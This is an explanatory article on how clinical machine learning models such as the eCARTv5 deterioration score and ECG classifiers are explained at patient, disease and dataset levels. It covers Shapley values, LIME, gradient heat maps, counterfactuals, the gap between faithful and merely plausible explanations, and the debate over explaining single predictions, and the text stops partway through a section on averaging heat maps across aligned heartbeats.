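# Explaining clinical machine learning for a patient, a disease and a dataset

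## What does it mean to explain a clinical model for a patient, a disease or a dataset?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate something about their health, usually as a probability. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, a plan for a checklist on how researchers should report such models, divides them into diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present now, and prognostic models, which estimate whether an event will happen later. Traditional models mostly use regression. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the model to the records of past patients. The resulting model can contain millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. According to ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, 71% of hospitals used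 predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024.

One such model, eCARTv5, estimates the probability that a patient on an ordinary hospital ward will die there or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built it from 901,491 admissions. Its 97 features, or inputs, include age, vital signs, laboratory values, the time of day and nurses' documentation. The model makes a new estimate whenever an observation enters the record, and the software rescales this to a score from 0 to 100. About 14% of readings at 97 or above, which the researchers treat as high risk, preceded death or a transfer to intensive care. Most high scores are therefore false alarms, so a nurse who sees one has good reason to ask why the score is high.

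Other models take in raw signals or images. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) studies neural networks that classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through twelve channels, called leads. The input is 2.5 seconds of signal, measured 100 times per second in each lead, for a total of 3,000 numbers. The output is a separate probability for each of 23 diagnostic statements, so the same recording can score high on several. The data are 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients in the PTB-XL dataset. A doctor can interpret a respiratory rate by itself but not a single voltage out of 3,000, so an explanation of an ECG model also has to translate its inputs into the waves and segments that cardiologists know.

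### Three questions about one model

Suppose the ECG model reports a high probability of a heart attack in the front wall of the heart for a woman in the emergency department, and her doctor wants to know why. A patient-level explanation describes why the model made its prediction for one patient. It often consists of attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%. The difference breaks down into +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications. The average is the reference here, meaning the patient or population with which this patient is compared. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* treats patient-level explanations as the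 most important in practice, because an anesthesiologist always decides about one person at one moment.

To judge whether the model applies a sound diagnostic rule, a cardiologist needs to know what it relies on when it predicts this kind of heart attack in any patient. A disease-level explanation describes this for one disease or class, and researchers usually build it from many patients. The cardiologist can compare the explanation with guidelines, which specify the parts of the ECG that matter for each condition.

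Hospitals, auditors and developers ask what the model relies on overall. A dataset-level explanation summarizes the model's behavior over all patients in a stated dataset. For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues list the most important variables as the highest respiratory rate in the past 24 hours, the concentration of oxygen delivered, the lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours and the heart rate. The dataset needs to be stated because a summary of the model over one population may not hold for another. About 32% of the patients in the eCARTv5 training data were Black, compared with 14% in the hospitals where the researchers tested it.

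For a single-outcome model such as eCARTv5, a disease-level explanation covers the few patients who deteriorate, while a dataset-level explanation covers everyone on the ward, most of whom are stable. The ECG model has 23 outputs, so an overall summary combines 23 different diagnostic questions.

In practice, several people often ask the dataset-level question. Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that more than one entity was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. *Supporting long-term condition management* recommends joint sessions in which data scientists show clinicians both overall and single-patient explanations, and the group looks for features that behave in biologically implausible ways.

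### Local, global, glocal

Most of the literature uses two words, "local" and "global", for these three levels. "Local" nearly always refers to the single patient, but the meaning of "global" varies much more. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the model's behavior across a whole dataset, usually the held-out test set. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a class of predictions, for example why a set of patients receives a diagnosis in general, which is a disease-level question. *Attri-Net* (2024), on a chest X-ray classifier, likewise counts average maps for each disease as part of a global explanation. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) pools ECG explanations by condition and also calls the result global. Wagner and colleagues had done something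 very similar with the same PTB-XL data and called it "glocal". They keep "global" for tests of whether a model uses a concept, meaning a property that clinicians can name, such as a wide QRS complex (the sharp spike in each heartbeat).

"Glocal" has no fixed meaning. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) lists some authors who use it for merging similar single-case explanations into general ones and others who use it for linking concepts to individual predictions. The paper itself uses it for explanations of any group of observations.

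The word "cohort" is more confusing, since clinicians already use it. In *Supporting long-term condition management*, "cohort level" means global. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), a cohort is the set of people who resemble one target person, and it is used to explain that person's case. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues, 2020) treats an explanation for a subgroup as global if the subgroup is considered a small population, and as local if the explanation collects its members' individual explanations. Pathologists also need to explain parts of a patient's data, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation of one patch of tissue on a slide as local.

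The philosophical paper *What is Interpretability?* treats "local" as a comparative word, so one explanation is local relative to another if it covers a subset of the other's cases. A disease-level explanation is then local relative to a dataset-level one and global relative to a patient-level one. On this view, the papers above do not really contradict each other, but "global" means little unless the cases are also specified, as they are in the terms "patient-level", "disease-level" and "dataset-level".

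### The model, the disease and the accuracy

Explanations at every level describe the model, but they are easy to mistake for descriptions of the disease, which is sometimes dangerous. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a risk model, published by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that had learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients typically received aggressive care. An accurate explanation of that model would list asthma among the factors that lower predicted risk, but a doctor who took this for a fact about asthma might withhold the care that produced the pattern.

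*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a common misreading in which a doctor uses attributions from a heart disease model as evidence of real-world statistical or causal relationships. The mistake is just as easy to make with factors that do matter biologically. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on fertility treatment, warns that the high importance of embryo quality in its model is not evidence that improving embryo quality would raise the chance of a live birth by a corresponding amount, or at all. The data are observational, and several of the predictors are correlated.

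Explaining a model can be a legitimate way to learn about a disease, but it takes more steps. Wagner and colleagues distinguish three uses of explanations: giving doctors side-information, auditing a model before deployment, and scientific discovery, where the model serves as a proxy for the relations in the data. They used attributions for discovery, to look for subtypes of heart attack. Such work produces a hypothesis about patients, which then has to be tested with other evidence.

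A model's accuracy is separate from the importance of its variables, and neither follows from the other. Churpek and colleagues report the two separately for eCARTv5. Their main measure of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen reading that preceded deterioration above one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. eCARTv5 scored 0.834 in its main retrospective test. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a model on 1,189 heart disease records purely to demonstrate explanation methods, and held back no data for testing. Its importance ranking still looked medically sensible, with the slope of the ST segment (a stretch of the ECG after the main spike) and the type of chest pain near the top. A second kind of model also gave these features high importance, but Padmanabhan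 and colleagues point out that such agreement does not show that either model predicts well for new patients.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell three types of brain tumor apart on MRI scans. The networks recognized pituitary tumors with over 94% accuracy, but the brightest point of the explanatory heat map fell inside the tumor in fewer than 13% of those images. Earlier work had found that information outside the tumor is enough to predict tumor type in this dataset. It is unknown whether these networks used that information, and we can't tell from their accuracy.

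A panel of 37 experts convened by the cancer society ESMO classed performance and generalizability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues, who cite the panel, argue that explanations are not always required but contribute strongly to trust, especially in high-stakes decisions.

### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) does the same job as eCARTv5 by adding up points for a patient's vital signs, so a nurse can calculate or check a score by hand. Small decision trees and regressions with few inputs are readable in the same way, and the literature calls such models intrinsically or inherently interpretable. Other models need a second procedure, called "post hoc" because it produces an explanation after training. Of the 31 evaluations with clinicians and other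 users that Gambetti and colleagues surveyed, over 80% used post-hoc methods.

A complex model can be more accurate than a readable one, but a hospital cannot assume that it is. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC, at 0.895 (higher than in its own validation study, which used different patients and a different sampling method). But NEWS, which can be calculated with pencil and paper, scored 0.829, matching one proprietary AI score, the Rothman Index (0.828), and beating another, the Epic Deterioration Index (0.808). With alarm thresholds set to catch about half of the readings that preceded deterioration, 17.3% of eCARTv5 alarms were right, compared with 9.5% for NEWS, 6.9% for the Rothman Index and 6.3% for the Epic Deterioration Index. Edelson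 is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that markets eCART, so eCARTv5's lead deserves some caution, but that interest does not explain why NEWS did as well as the other two commercial scores.

The line between readable and unreadable models is not sharp, and researchers classify some methods differently. Padmanabhan and colleagues classify the importance scores of tree-based models as post-hoc, while Gambetti and colleagues call them an intrinsic component of a black box. Gambetti's and Innani's classifications both treat "attention weights", which some neural networks compute as they process an input, as intrinsic. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) cite attention as a cautionary example, because researchers assumed it was inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the network reaches its output.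 They argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs checking like any other claim.

### Faithful or only plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg, who write about language models, insist on separating the two because an explanation can have either without the other. The worst case, in their view, is a plausible but unfaithful explanation given to someone who has to act on it. They imagine a judge who relies on one to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. A doctor deciding on a treatment is in much the same position.

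Asking experts whether an explanation looks right can only measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people would not need the explanation if they already knew how the model worked. Users making better decisions with explanations than without is also not enough to show that the explanations reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

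An explanation can agree with medical guidelines without being faithful to the model. Gumpfer and colleagues ran two explanation methods on the same ECG model for ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Guidelines direct doctors to the ST segment for this diagnosis. One method assigned 4.6% of the relevance to that segment and the other 63.8%. A cardiologist would prefer the second result, but the study measured agreement with the guideline, not faithfulness to the model, as Gumpfer and colleagues note. If a model does not use the ST segment, a faithful explanation should show that.

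To test an explanation's faithfulness, researchers erase the regions of the input that it ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Akter and colleagues did this after retraining their tumor network with an extra objective meant to keep its heat maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped, though they did not measure whether it did so. The share of the heat map inside the tumor rose from 11% to 18%, which made the maps more plausible, or closer to what a radiologist would hope to see. Faithfulness did not consistently improve, however, as results got better on one of three tests, got worse on another and stayed the same on the third. The study covers only one dataset and one type of network, and the results of such tests depend on what replaces the erased pixels, because a scan with a blank patch is unlike anything the model saw in training.

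Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever be found, because any explanation simplifies the model. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs. A method may describe a model well for one group of similar patients and badly for another.

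## What does an explanation of one patient's prediction show?

Nearly every patient-level method compares the model's prediction for a patient with what it would predict if some of the patient's data were different. The method either changes the data or calculates how the prediction would respond to a small change, and presents the result as attributions, a heat map or an altered version of the patient's data. Methods try different changes, so two of them can give different answers about the same patient and model even if both calculations are correct.

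A toy model estimates the risk that a patient with a severe infection will die in the hospital. It uses only two features, the patient's age (over 75 or not) and lactate (high or normal). Lactate can build up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The predicted risk is 5% for a patient who is neither over 75 nor has high lactate, 10% with age over 75 alone, 20% with high lactate alone and 45% with both. An 80-year-old man with high lactate gets a prediction of 45%, and his doctor asks how much of it comes from the lactate.

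### Shapley values

How much a feature contributes to a prediction depends on which feature we add first. In this example, a patient with neither high lactate nor older age has a predicted risk of 5%. Adding lactate first raises the risk by 15 points, to 20%, and adding age then raises it by 25, to 45%. In the opposite order, age adds 5 points and lactate adds 35. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Lactate gets (15 + 35) / 2 = 25 points and age gets (25 + 5) / 2 = 15, which add up to the 40 points between 5% and 45%.

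The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. For a model with n features, the attribution of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's prediction when the features in S have the patient's values and the others have the reference's values. The last bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

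Shapley values have four attractive properties. They add up exactly to the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference's. A feature that never changes the prediction gets zero, and two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same value. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two models. Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties, which helps explain why, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note, many people consider Shapley values the gold standard for explaining individual predictions.

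Researchers can rarely calculate the exact values by brute force, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. The 97 features of eCARTv5 would give more than 10^29 sets. Researchers instead use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that either use the structure of a particular type of model or estimate the values from a sample.

The additive form also leaves out interactions between variables. If the lactate were normal, the model would predict 10%, not the 20% a doctor might infer from reading that lactate contributed 25 of the 45 points. High lactate and old age together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley formula gives half of that surplus to each. Such combinations are common in medicine. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a raised ST segment in two of the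 chest leads of an ECG, which is not abnormal in itself but suggests ischemia when certain other changes accompany it.

### The reference is part of the claim

So far the comparison has been with a patient who has neither feature. The same man, the same model and the same formula give different attributions against other references:

| Reference patient | Reference's risk | Lactate | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
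| 75 or under, normal lactate | 5% | +25 | +15 |
| Over 75, normal lactate | 10% | +35 | 0 |
| 75 or under, high lactate | 20% | 0 | +25 |

Age contributes nothing when the comparison is an older patient with normal lactate, because the two patients do not differ in age. All three rows are correct. The first explains why this man's risk is higher than that of a younger patient with normal lactate. The second explains why it is higher than that of other people his age, which is probably what a doctor on a geriatric ward wants to know. The statement "Lactate contributed 25 points" is incomplete unless it also says who the patient is being compared with.

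Most software compares the patient with a whole group and averages the results. If 80% of the group are younger and 20% older, all with normal lactate, the average risk is 6%, lactate gets 27 points and age gets 12. If a hospital's reference group had more elderly patients, lactate would get more points and age fewer for the same man and the same model.

Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the average patient may not resemble a typical clinical case, and that SHAP values should not be used to compare individuals from different subgroups. In their heart disease data, the attributions for patient 22 sum to −0.19, which puts the patient's predicted risk about 36% below the average. These figures imply an average prediction of around 53%, so a below-average risk can still be high. The scale also needs checking, because some SHAP plots show log-odds, where 0.15 does not mean 15 percentage points.

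There are two ways to fill in the features outside S. The calculation above inserts the reference's values. With many features, this can create patients who could hardly exist, such as one with failing kidneys and perfect kidney tests, and the model's predictions for them may be meaningless. Such patients are also a security weakness. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, cite work showing that SHAP can be fooled, and recommend keeping samples unlike the real data out of the calculation. The second method uses values from real patients who share the features in S, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses because that feature is correlated with one it does use. If low bicarbonate usually accompanies high lactate, for example, a model that uses only lactate may appear to rely on bicarbonate. The first method is better for a doctor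 who wants to know what the model computes, and the second may be better for one who wants to know which findings accompany a high prediction.

### LIME

Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME) approximates the complex model with a simple one that is meant to hold only for cases similar to the patient's. The software creates many altered copies of the patient's data, runs the complex model on each, and gives more weight to the copies most like the original. It then fits the simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to these predictions, and the weights in that sum are the explanation.

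A single voltage on an ECG is a poor feature, so LIME alters whole segments of the signal. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* uses LIME this way and gives a positive value to each segment that raises the predicted probability.

For the toy model, suppose that LIME uses all four combinations of lactate and age and weights them equally. The best-fitting formula then gives lactate 25 points and age 15, the same as the Shapley values, but it is wrong by 5 points for every combination. Now suppose instead that a combination's weight falls to a quarter for each feature that differs from the man's. Lactate gets 31 points and age 21. The formula now predicts about 44% for the man himself, close to the model's 45%, but about −8% for a patient with neither feature. That is reasonable for someone interested only in this man, but the attributions changed because of a setting that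 a doctor would never see. They also no longer add up to the 40-point difference between the model's predictions for him and for a patient with neither feature.

LIME's random sampling also adds variation, so two runs on the same patient can differ. The output doesn't show any of this. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) gives a hypothetical LIME explanation of a high risk of kidney failure that lists 25% for advanced age, 20% for high blood pressure and 15% for high creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove). A SHAP plot could show the same three features in the same order, but the numbers would mean something different.

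### Heat maps from gradients

Most neural networks allow a faster approach. The gradient of a prediction with respect to one input is how fast the prediction would change if that input changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel of an image or every voltage in an ECG. A saliency map colors each input by the size of its gradient. SmoothGrad produces a less speckled map by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the resulting maps.

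A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If a network already gives atrial fibrillation a probability close to 1, a small change to one feature of the ECG may not move that probability, so the feature that raised it can have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients deals with this by moving in small steps from a reference signal, often a flat line, to the patient's ECG. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each average by the difference between the patient's value and the reference value. The results add up to the difference between the two predictions, as Shapley values do, and they depend on the reference in the same way. No patient with a flat ECG has a normal outcome, so it is not obvious what a comparison with a flat line means clinically.

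Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) works on the last layers of the network instead of the raw input. A convolutional network passes its input through many filters, each responding to a pattern, and the final layer records where each filter responded. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* describes the method for a network that takes ECG images as input. The software calculates the gradient of the chosen diagnosis with respect to each filter's responses and averages these gradients to get one weight per filter. It then multiplies each filter's response map by its weight, adds the maps together and lays the result over the ECG. The combined map highlights regions where the filters that favor the diagnosis responded. It is blurry because the final layer has far fewer positions than the original signal.

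Even a sharp map would tell clinicians only "where to look but not what to see", as Grote puts it. Arends and colleagues give the example of a heat map that highlights the T wave, the bump that follows each heartbeat's main spike. The network could be responding to the wave's height, its shape or its distance from the start of the spike, which mean different things to a cardiologist. Arends and colleagues rank explanations from 0, a bare prediction, to 5, an expert's reasoning, and put heat maps at level 1.

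### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the patient's data that would change the prediction. Suppose the hospital's alarm sounds at a predicted risk of 25%. For the man with high lactate, either of two changes would have prevented the alarm. His predicted risk would be 10% with normal lactate, or 20% if he were 75 or younger. Counterfactuals don't require dividing credit among features. They also show directly that the prediction falls by 35 points without the high lactate, which the additive attributions did not show.

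There are often many counterfactuals for one patient, and the software has to choose among them. It usually looks for a small change, which requires a way to compare a change in lactate with a change in age. It also has to avoid impossible patients. On an ECG, a network's output may flip after tiny changes scattered over thousands of voltages, from which a cardiologist would learn nothing. Newer methods therefore use a second, generative model to produce a realistic altered ECG, for example one with a shorter PR interval (the delay between the start of the signal in the upper chambers and the main spike). Arends and colleagues did not test any of these methods, but think they could reach level 2 or 3 on their scale because they show how a recognizable feature affects the prediction. However, the result also depends on the generative model. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection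 from electrocardiograms* (2025), medical professionals preferred saliency maps to pictures of counterfactuals.

### How reliable are the attributions?

Arends and colleagues ran the most extensive test on ECGs, comparing 12 attribution methods. Their dataset holds 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. Each ECG is a median beat, a single representative heartbeat that software computes from a ten-second recording. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values. They used nearly all the ECGs for training and only 1,351, from 250 patients, for testing, because producing the attribution maps takes a lot of computation. The networks were accurate, with a mean AUROC above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

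Researchers first applied different explanation methods to the same ECG and network, then correlated the resulting heat maps. A correlation of 1 means that two maps show the same pattern, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Mathematically similar methods sometimes agreed, with a correlation of 0.96 for one pair, but correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low. The methods measure different quantities, so this does not prove that any of them is wrong. However, a doctor who sees a heat map for a patient is seeing one of several quite different maps, and which one depends on the method somebody chose.

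The next comparison applied the same method to networks with different starting values. For most methods, the mean correlation between the networks' maps was 0.41 to 0.65. It was lowest for Guided GradCAM, a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, at 0.29, and highest for SmoothGrad, at 0.82. Even for sinus rhythm, the normal heartbeat, where only a few parts of the signal should matter, the average correlation was 0.57.

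Arends and colleagues treat this as a failure of consistency, citing a principle that functionally equivalent networks should get the same attributions. That seems too harsh to me as a general verdict on the methods, because two networks can be equally accurate without being functionally equivalent. They may use different parts of the ECG, in which case faithful maps should differ. Either way, if a hospital's vendor retrains the model on the same data, a patient's prediction may stay the same while its explanation changes, so the explanation cannot be a stable fact about the patient's heart.

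Two further experiments tested faithfulness more directly. In one, Arends and colleagues replaced the learned weights of an atrial fibrillation network with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then stop resembling the original. Most did, but maps from saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (another gradient method) kept some resemblance even when the whole network was random. Grote describes an earlier test of this kind on images, by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, in which maps often stayed the same.

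In the other experiment, they altered the 30% of each ECG that a method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy the network lost. With SmoothGrad's ranking, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. For most methods it fell to about 0.75, and for Grad-CAM only to 0.92, so the network did not need most of what Grad-CAM highlighted. SmoothGrad had the best results for consistency and for finding what the network needs, but it was one of the three methods that failed the randomization test. Some of its consistency may come from the shape of the ECG rather than from anything the network learned.

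Other studies rank the methods differently. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) compared eleven and found Grad-CAM the most appropriate. Two of its three measures assess whether the map highlights the right place, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and this may explain some of the disagreement. *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* (Storås, Mæland and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods on a network trained to measure ECG intervals and amplitudes. This is a good test case because cardiologists know which part of the signal each measurement comes from. Medical experts judged the methods by eye, and the researchers also tested them by altering the input. No method was best throughout, though some were clearly inferior, and the experts' judgments differed considerably from the results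 of the alteration test.

Storås and colleagues recommend applying several methods to find the most suitable one. That is sensible for a developer who can test each method on the task. A doctor with five conflicting maps of one patient has no such test, and could easily choose the map that fits the diagnosis they already had in mind.

Individual models can do better. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that removing the top-ranked 20% of features cut its network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random ranking. This check is easy to run, and it is reasonable to expect a vendor that shows heat maps to doctors to publish one. But it supports the method only on average, so the map for a particular patient may still be wrong.

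### The dispute over single decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to give clinicians trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about an individual patient. They prefer rigorous validation of models, both on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues similarly warn about post-hoc explanations.

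Ghassemi and colleagues argue that a doctor can read too much into an explanation. Suppose a heat map highlights the kidney in a scan. The doctor assumes that the model recognized a kidney, but the map shows only that those pixels affected the prediction. The model could have responded to the image's texture or to an artifact in the same place. The doctor has no way to check and relies on intuition instead. They accept that explanations can help developers study a model's general behavior by looking for patterns across many cases.

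In a direct reply, Cinà and colleagues accept this account for images (the kidney example is theirs) but argue that it applies much less to health records, where each feature has a clear meaning. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose and body mass index, the doctor knows what these are and can consider whether the prediction makes sense. I think the reply is right about the ambiguity of pixels but does not address the other difficulties.

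 Lactate and age are perfectly clear features, and the toy model still gave lactate 0, 25 or 35 points depending on the reference.

Cinà and colleagues' second reply is that doctors never rely on an explanation alone. A lesion on a CT scan may look like an infection while the blood tests show no sign of one, and doctors weigh such conflicts every day. They can weigh an explanation in the same way. If it shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor has a specific reason to set the prediction aside. As for users who misread explanations, Cinà and colleagues point out that researchers constantly misuse p-values, and that the usual remedy is to train them rather than abolish significance tests.

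Grote observes that validating a model's overall performance may not establish that it is reliable in an individual case, just as a drug's average effect does not determine the best treatment for one person. Performance also may not carry over to a new hospital. He cites a model for diabetic eye disease that had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Still, a validation study provides much better evidence that a model is usually right than a heat map does, and Cinà and colleagues do not dispute this. They call thorough evaluation the default and say that explanations cannot replace it.

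The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Cinà and colleagues also concede that the methods may not be mature enough for guidelines to require them, and propose that developers who use one should have to justify their choice. Their position has softened since the 2022 preprint of their article, where they called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control". In the 2025 version, they called it "a useful tool". The two camps still disagree about whether clinicians should see explanations of single predictions at all. The answer depends partly on how seeing them changes clinicians' decisions, which needs to be tested in trials.

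Some defenders make an ethical case instead. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* links explainability to informed consent and legal liability, and concludes that omitting it threatens core ethical values in medicine. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* replies in effect that these goals are laudable, but that current post-hoc methods cannot give the reasons behind an individual prediction. This matters for consent because an unfaithful explanation leaves the patient no better informed.

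### What a doctor can do with the explanation

The safest use of an explanation is to check an input. If most of a high score comes from lactate, the doctor can look up the result and may find that the sample is a day old, that someone mistyped the number or that the blood came from another patient. The explanation does not need to be exactly right for this, because the doctor uses the record to confirm any error.

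An explanation can also draw attention to an implausible reason for a prediction. Grote recounts a study of models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Many of the models relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A heat map that highlights a text marker is a good reason to distrust the prediction and notify whoever maintains the model. It is not conclusive, because the explanation method may be at fault or the model may have found a real pattern that doctors do not know about. Repeating the explanation with another method or reference is a sensible first step.

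A plausible reason is much weaker evidence in the model's favor. The toy model predicts a 45% risk of death for every patient over 75 with high lactate. If its predictions are well calibrated, about 45 of 100 such patients will die. All 100 get the same explanation, with 25 points for lactate and 15 for age, so it cannot help the doctor tell which of them will die.

The explanation also does not show that changing a feature would help, as the asthma model illustrated. A treatment that lowered the man's lactate without curing the infection might not change his real risk, even though the model would then predict 10%. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models, warns that lactate, mechanical ventilation and the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure) may all reflect how sick the patient is or how treatment is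 going. A model might therefore predict a lower risk if a vasopressor were stopped, even though stopping it could kill the patient.

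## How are patients' explanations combined into a pattern for a disease?

A cardiologist who wants to know what an ECG model usually relies on when it reports a heart attack cannot study thousands of heat maps one at a time. Averaging the maps would summarize them, but only if the same position means the same thing in every patient. eCARTv5 meets this condition because the respiratory rate is the same feature in every record. An ECG network, however, receives a few seconds of signal that start at an arbitrary moment. The 120th measurement may fall on the tall spike of a heartbeat in one patient and between two beats in the next, so an average of the raw maps would blur them together. Images have the same problem, as Schrouff and colleagues point out: a pixel's importance applies only to one image, and simple averaging cannot reveal which pixels matter for a whole class of images.

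### Lining up the heartbeats

Heartbeats are easier to align than most data because a normal beat follows a fixed sequence. A small bump (the P wave) comes first, then a dip, a tall peak and another dip (together called the QRS complex), and then the broader T wave. Wagner and colleagues used this sequence to combine heat maps from the PTB-XL dataset.

The researchers first trained a separate network to divide each ECG into 24 parts, such as the peak of the P wave or the stretch between the Q and R peaks. They trained it on the output of an existing program, and its labels matched that program's at 75% of time points. Where the labels differed, the researchers inspected the signals and found their network more reliable. For each time point, the network gives a probability for each part instead of a single label, which helps with parts that last only an instant.

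The software then finds each R peak and cuts out the section from 300 milliseconds before it to 500 milliseconds after, in both the signal and the heat map. At 100 measurements per second, every beat becomes 80 points in each of the twelve leads, with the R peak always in the same place. Wagner and colleagues combined the beats within each recording, and then across the 100 recordings for which the model predicted the highest probability of the disease.

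This alignment gets worse further from the R peak, because the delay between the P wave and the spike varies from patient to patient. Averaging by part of the heartbeat avoids the problem. For each lead and each part, the calculation is:

relevance = Σ a(t) × p(t) / Σ p(t)

Here a(t) is the attribution at time t, and p(t) is the probability that time t belongs to the part. Suppose four successive moments have attributions of 1, 4, 3 and 2, and their probabilities of belonging to the ST segment are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The numerator is 0 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 and the denominator is 2, so the ST segment gets a relevance of 3. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities keeps a long part from scoring highly just because it is long.

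Gumpfer and colleagues instead stretch or shrink every beat to 500 time steps. This lines up the beginning and end of each beat but removes its real duration. For example, a delay of 220 milliseconds between the start of the P wave and the QRS complex is abnormal, since the usual limit is 200. At 50 beats a minute, that delay takes up 18% of the beat, while a normal delay of 160 milliseconds at 75 beats a minute takes up 20%, so the abnormal delay looks shorter after rescaling. The network received the real timing, but the combined map doesn't show it.

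Averaging single beats also loses the rhythm, including the irregular gaps between beats that help doctors recognize atrial fibrillation. Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, averaged beats for atrial fibrillation and for left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that delays activation of the heart's left main chamber. They consider their results for the block more robust because it changes the shape of each beat.

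### A test with a known answer

Before combining heat maps, Wagner and colleagues checked the explanation methods with the same kind of test as Storås and colleagues. They trained networks to measure the height of the P wave, the R peak or the T wave in each lead. If a network measures the P wave in lead V1, one of the six chest leads, a good heat map should be brightest at that wave in that lead.

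They compared saliency maps, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing it among the neurons that contributed, until every input has a share. They tested each method on three measurements with both a shallow and a deep network, which gave six tests of whether the highest attribution fell around the correct wave. Only saliency maps passed all six. The other methods often favored the R peak, even when the network was measuring something else.

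Saliency therefore became the reference method for the rest of the study. But according to the caption of the study's own plots, all four methods wrongly gave the QRS complex more relevance than the wave in question, so it is hard to say that saliency clearly passed. LRP and integrated gradients were also better than saliency at identifying the correct chest lead, though saliency was better among the six limb leads and varied less between patients.

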